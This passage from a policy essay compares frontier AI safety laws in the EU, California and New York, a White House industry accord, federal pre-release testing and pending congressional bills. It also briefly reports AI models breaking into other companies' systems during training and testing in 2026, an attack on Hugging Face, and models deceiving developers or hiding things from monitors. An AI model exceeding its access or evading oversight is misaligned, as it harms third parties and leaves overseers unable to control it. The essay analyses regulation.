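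Robinson says the need for this expertise is new because today's systems are far more dangerous than those of six months earlier. Mowshowitz disagrees and says companies should have prepared in advance. The January incident supports Mowshowitz because it happened about nine months before Robinson resigned.

The essay also revived an argument about "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing models gradually and learning from what goes wrong. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon called it a massive success because, if AI has become too dangerous to develop much further, people will have learned this through gradual release. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, regrets promoting the idea. He accepts that companies must learn some things from experience, but objects when they release products with flaws they already know about. His distinction also applies to the incidents.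 Anthropic may have needed a real attack to learn how far Mythos 5 would go, but it could have checked beforehand whether its tests were connected to the internet.

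## What the law and government agreements require

The main laws on frontier AI, in the European Union, California and New York, do not require a developer to get a regulator to accept its safety argument before releasing a model. The EU comes closest, because companies that follow its code of practice must explain to a regulator why they consider the risks acceptable.

### The EU, California and New York

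The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models could pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), drafted by independent experts, sets out one way to meet these duties in its safety and security chapter. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must still show that it complies with the Act. Meta declined to sign in 2025.

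The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) came into force in January 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments in March 2026 that aligned New York's RAISE Act with California's law, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | EU AI Act and Code | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
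|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Providers of models with systemic risk | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations; most duties apply only if revenue exceeds $500 million a year | Much the same as California |
| What the company must assess | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and other systemic risks it identifies | Risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage, through weapons, cyberattacks or other crimes by a model, or loss of control | Much the same as California |
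| What it must file or publish | A safety framework, and a model report by the time of release | A public framework, a public report by the time of each release, and regular summaries to the state of risks from internal use | Documents modelled on California's |
| Does internal use count? | Partly: the company must manage risks during development, but the model report is due only when it puts the model on the market | Yes | Yes |
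| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Who checks | The Commission's AI Office | The Office of Emergency Services receives reports; the Attorney General enforces the law | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, and the Attorney General |
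| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, a 3% fine would be $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes and prohibits it from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A promise to test a model before release therefore becomes a legal duty rather than a voluntary commitment. But the developer writes the framework and can weaken it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law would not have prevented Anthropic from dropping its general commitment to pause.

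California and New York both considered stronger rules. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that earlier proposals in California included third-party audits. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a large developer to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law has no such ban. Even under the original bill, the company would have judged its own model first, and the state would have stepped in afterwards.

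### How close the EU's model report comes to a safety case

A signatory of the Code must give the AI Office its model report before putting the model on the market, as BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains. The AI Office may let the company submit the report up to 15 business days late if the company is acting in good faith and promptly files an interim report with its main justification.

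Much of the required content would be familiar to someone who writes safety cases. The company must:

- describe the model and how it expects people to use it
- justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margin it has allowed
- state the foreseeable conditions in which that justification would no longer hold
- explain how it decided to go ahead, and whether outsiders contributed to the decision
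- provide its test results and any reports from independent evaluators.

The third item requires something like a list of defeaters. The Code also requires the company to decide in advance what level of risk it will accept, and to stop if a model exceeds it. SaferAI found in 2025 that no company had done this in a way that outsiders could check. The company still chooses the level, and the Code does not require one as strict as those in nuclear power.

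Signatories must normally also have qualified outsiders test the model. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search early for suitable evaluators and find none. Testing the model is a narrower job than reviewing the company's whole argument.

The largest difference from a safety case regime is that the AI Office doesn't have to approve the report. A British offshore operator has to wait for the regulator to accept its safety case, whereas an AI company in Europe could submit its report one day and launch the next. The office can ask questions or test the model itself, and the Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission's powers to enforce these rules began in August 2026.

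The Code also only partly covers internal use. A company may never need to write a model report for a model it uses only for its own research, even if it is the company's most capable model.

### California's law after a year

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment published a year after SB 53 passed, treats the law mainly as a way to produce evidence. Governments may lock in bad policies if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 lets companies design their own risk management but requires them to disclose it, so that later laws can draw on better information. The approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the governor commissioned.

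Singer and colleagues call California's SB 53 a critical first step, but say the state still needs to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and respond to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research. They also consider some basic choices unsettled, such as how much detail a framework should contain and how officials should sort through incident reports. They note that SB 53 has already inspired similar rules in New York and Illinois.

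The first of the three gaps is serious for a law meant to "trust but verify". A large developer must disclose how much it used outside evaluators, but it can comply by saying it used none. California has no equivalent of the verifier who inspects critical equipment on an oil platform.

Incident reporting is also weak, because the laws define incidents narrowly. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that California and New York generally define a critical safety incident by actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, or by a model deceiving its developer to evade controls. A model that breaks into another company's database without hurting anyone may fall outside the definition. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models did this several times in 2026, and outsiders learned more about the companies' controls from those incidents than from any filing.

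The public can't easily judge how well companies comply. Anyone can read the frameworks and release reports, but companies send the summaries about internal use to the state, which doesn't have to publish them. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report on incidents, with the details combined and anonymised. Until then, there is limited evidence on whether SB 53 has made any model safer.

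### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed a one-page agreement with OpenAI's president and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) reports that the agreement contains no penalties and does not specify who will choose the outside auditors or what standards they will apply.

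Under the accord, each company promises to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee the results. This improves on rules that begin at release, because it also covers training.

According to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the outside assessor checks whether the controls "are operating as intended". This is narrower than assessing whether the model is safe enough. An auditor could confirm that a monitor runs on every system the company listed without checking whether the monitor would catch a model that was hiding something. Haddon-Cave criticised auditors of British military safety cases for a similar habit of checking the process but not the argument.

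CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies met administration officials on 3 December and agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors could therefore start work a month before there are agreed standards to audit against. Each company will also "aim" to have its board committee review compliance by the end of January.

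The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for the industry. A permanent standards body could grow out of these meetings and might give auditors something consistent to measure. But the accord gives the group no power to stop a member from releasing a model, and the members would be writing the standards for their own products.

### Federal testing before release

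The American government also tests some models before release. In June, Trump ordered a voluntary system for this testing, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, does much of the testing. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, says the center has completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. It also says developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none.

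*'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported in August that the White House had decided not to publish its framework for vetting models and would share the details only with companies that might take part. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) suggests that the administration's current approach amounts to requiring approval before release. If so, companies may already be waiting for the government's agreement in practice. But the system is officially voluntary, and outsiders can't tell what a company has to show about a model or what would happen if it released the model against the government's wishes.

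### Who could block a release under the pending proposals

Members of Congress and AI companies have proposed several plans that would give the government formal power to stop a model, but none has become law.

| Proposal | Who could block a model | On what showing |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan's revised version) | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | The model is dangerous. Independent organisations would test it, but there would be no binding federal safety standards. |
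| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | The same kind of regulator, by withholding approval | The developer needs approval before it can release an advanced model. Independent organisations would check it. |
| SAFE AI Act (Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | The Commerce Secretary | The model seems unacceptably dangerous. It must also meet government standards, and government evaluators inside the company would test it before internal or public use. |
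| AI Kill Switch Act (Reps. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran) | The Department of Homeland Security | A serious incident has occurred. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown. |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | There is a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escaped model. |
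| Dario Amodei's plan | A government authority | The model poses an unacceptable risk to society, or lacks the safeguards required for its level of ability. |

Only the MONITOR Act requires approval before release. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to persuade a judge that the danger was large and near. A review like METR's in October, which found Anthropic's argument inadequate but the risk probably low, could lead a licensing regulator to withhold approval. Under Anthropic's draft, the same review would give the Commerce Department almost no grounds for a court case.

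Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the draft would also override some state laws. Amodei's plan, which he published on 30 November, is much stronger. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) explains that the authority could block training and internal use as well as release, and that states could go further than federal law in many areas. Companies would also have to assess the risks before training a new frontier model. After a large jump in ability, they would wait roughly 60 to 90 days before using the model to improve its successor. Anthropic is testing a 14-day version of this wait on its own models.

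Amodei's principles don't specify how strong the evidence of "unacceptable" risk must be or who must produce it, so a bill based on them could end up close to either the MONITOR Act or Anthropic's earlier draft. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even Anthropic's practices "woefully inadequate", which is a reason for lawmakers not to treat them as the standard. Representative Greg Casar, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further and have proposed banning AI too powerful for humans to control.

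Of the three bills Hashim and colleagues discuss, the SAFE AI Act has the widest coverage and is the only one with a Republican sponsor. It would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. By then, developers could have released several new generations of models.

The Kill Switch Act's definitions may exclude the kind of attack that preceded it. Its sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, which began in a test of an unreleased model. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers systems offered to other people and excludes incidents during structured testing.

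A proposal from Representative Pramila Jayapal is closer to a safety case regime than any of the bills are. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that developers of high-risk systems would have to demonstrate safety in isolated government facilities and get federal approval before release. The proposal would also break up large technology firms. Jayapal has published only a framework, which does not yet define an "AI company".

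Democrats take control of Congress in January, which improves the prospects for new AI rules. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) adds that some Republicans may support such rules, but that Trump has resisted anything that could hold the industry back.

### Should developers have to wait for approval?

Supporters of approval before release argue that a company that has spent billions of dollars on a model has a conflict of interest and is badly placed to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable to everyone else. "No industry gets to police itself," Congresswoman Sara Jacobs said in a statement from her office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy, her Republican co-sponsor, said that companies should be able to show they have done their homework before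 their systems go into wide use.

Approval also puts the burden of proof on the developer. If the government had to prove danger instead, a release could go ahead after an inconclusive result, like that of Anthropic's biology tests. Under approval, the developer must respond to such a result by finding better evidence or adding safeguards. Usually only the developer can do this, because it has the model, the staff and the records.

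A rule that binds every large developer would also ease Anthropic's worry that careless competitors would continue if it paused, because its American competitors would have to meet the same standard. Foreign developers might not have to, unless they wanted to sell in the United States.

The most obvious drawback is delay. METR took 67 and 83 days to review chapters of Anthropic's August report, and a wait that long before every release would take up a large share of a model's commercial life. It would hold back useful models, including those that help companies find and fix flaws in their software, along with dangerous ones. Reviewing most of the argument during training would shorten the wait, but developers would have to start writing it much earlier than they do now.

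Scarce expertise may be a harder problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on one blueprint for federal oversight, warns that an approval gate would be only as effective as CAISI's capacity allows. If five companies each submitted a new model every two months, CAISI would have 30 models a year to review. If each review took four person-months, as Barrett and colleagues' review of DeepMind's safety case did, the work would take 120 person-months a year, or roughly ten people working full time. Their review covered only one type of harm, so covering four would take about 40 people.

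Forty specialists would be a small staff for a government agency, but the field has few such people and companies compete for them. Of the people who worked on Carnegie's study of SB 53, one has since moved to Anthropic, one to OpenAI and one to California's Office of Emergency Services. The institute suggests that because there are only about five frontier developers, government assessors could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. The SAFE AI Act takes this approach, while the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts rely on independent organisations.

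Approval can also turn into a formality. If a regulator publishes a list of tests, companies will learn to pass them, and the tests may become a worse measure of danger each year. An overworked agency may approve whatever arrives in the right format, and its approval would falsely reassure people, as the Nimrod's safety case did. Asking for a safety argument instead of fixed test scores reduces this risk, but only if the reviewers are good enough to reject a bad argument.

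Large companies can afford lawyers and safety teams more easily than small ones, so requiring approval could protect large companies from competition. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller developers were already unhappy about the government's private vetting framework. Most of the laws and proposals deal with this problem by exempting smaller developers. Anthropic's framework, as Baker Botts describes it, would apply only to developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. However, California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may also pose catastrophic risks in the future, and that further legislation might then be needed.

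Requiring approval before public release would not have prevented the break-ins of 2026, which happened during training and testing. To cover those stages, a regulator would need a say before a company starts a risky training run or gives a model access to its internal systems, much as Britain's nuclear regulator can set a hold point before construction. The SAFE AI Act and Amodei's plan both extend to internal use, but they would also require the regulator to make many more decisions, often about unfinished models with little evidence available.
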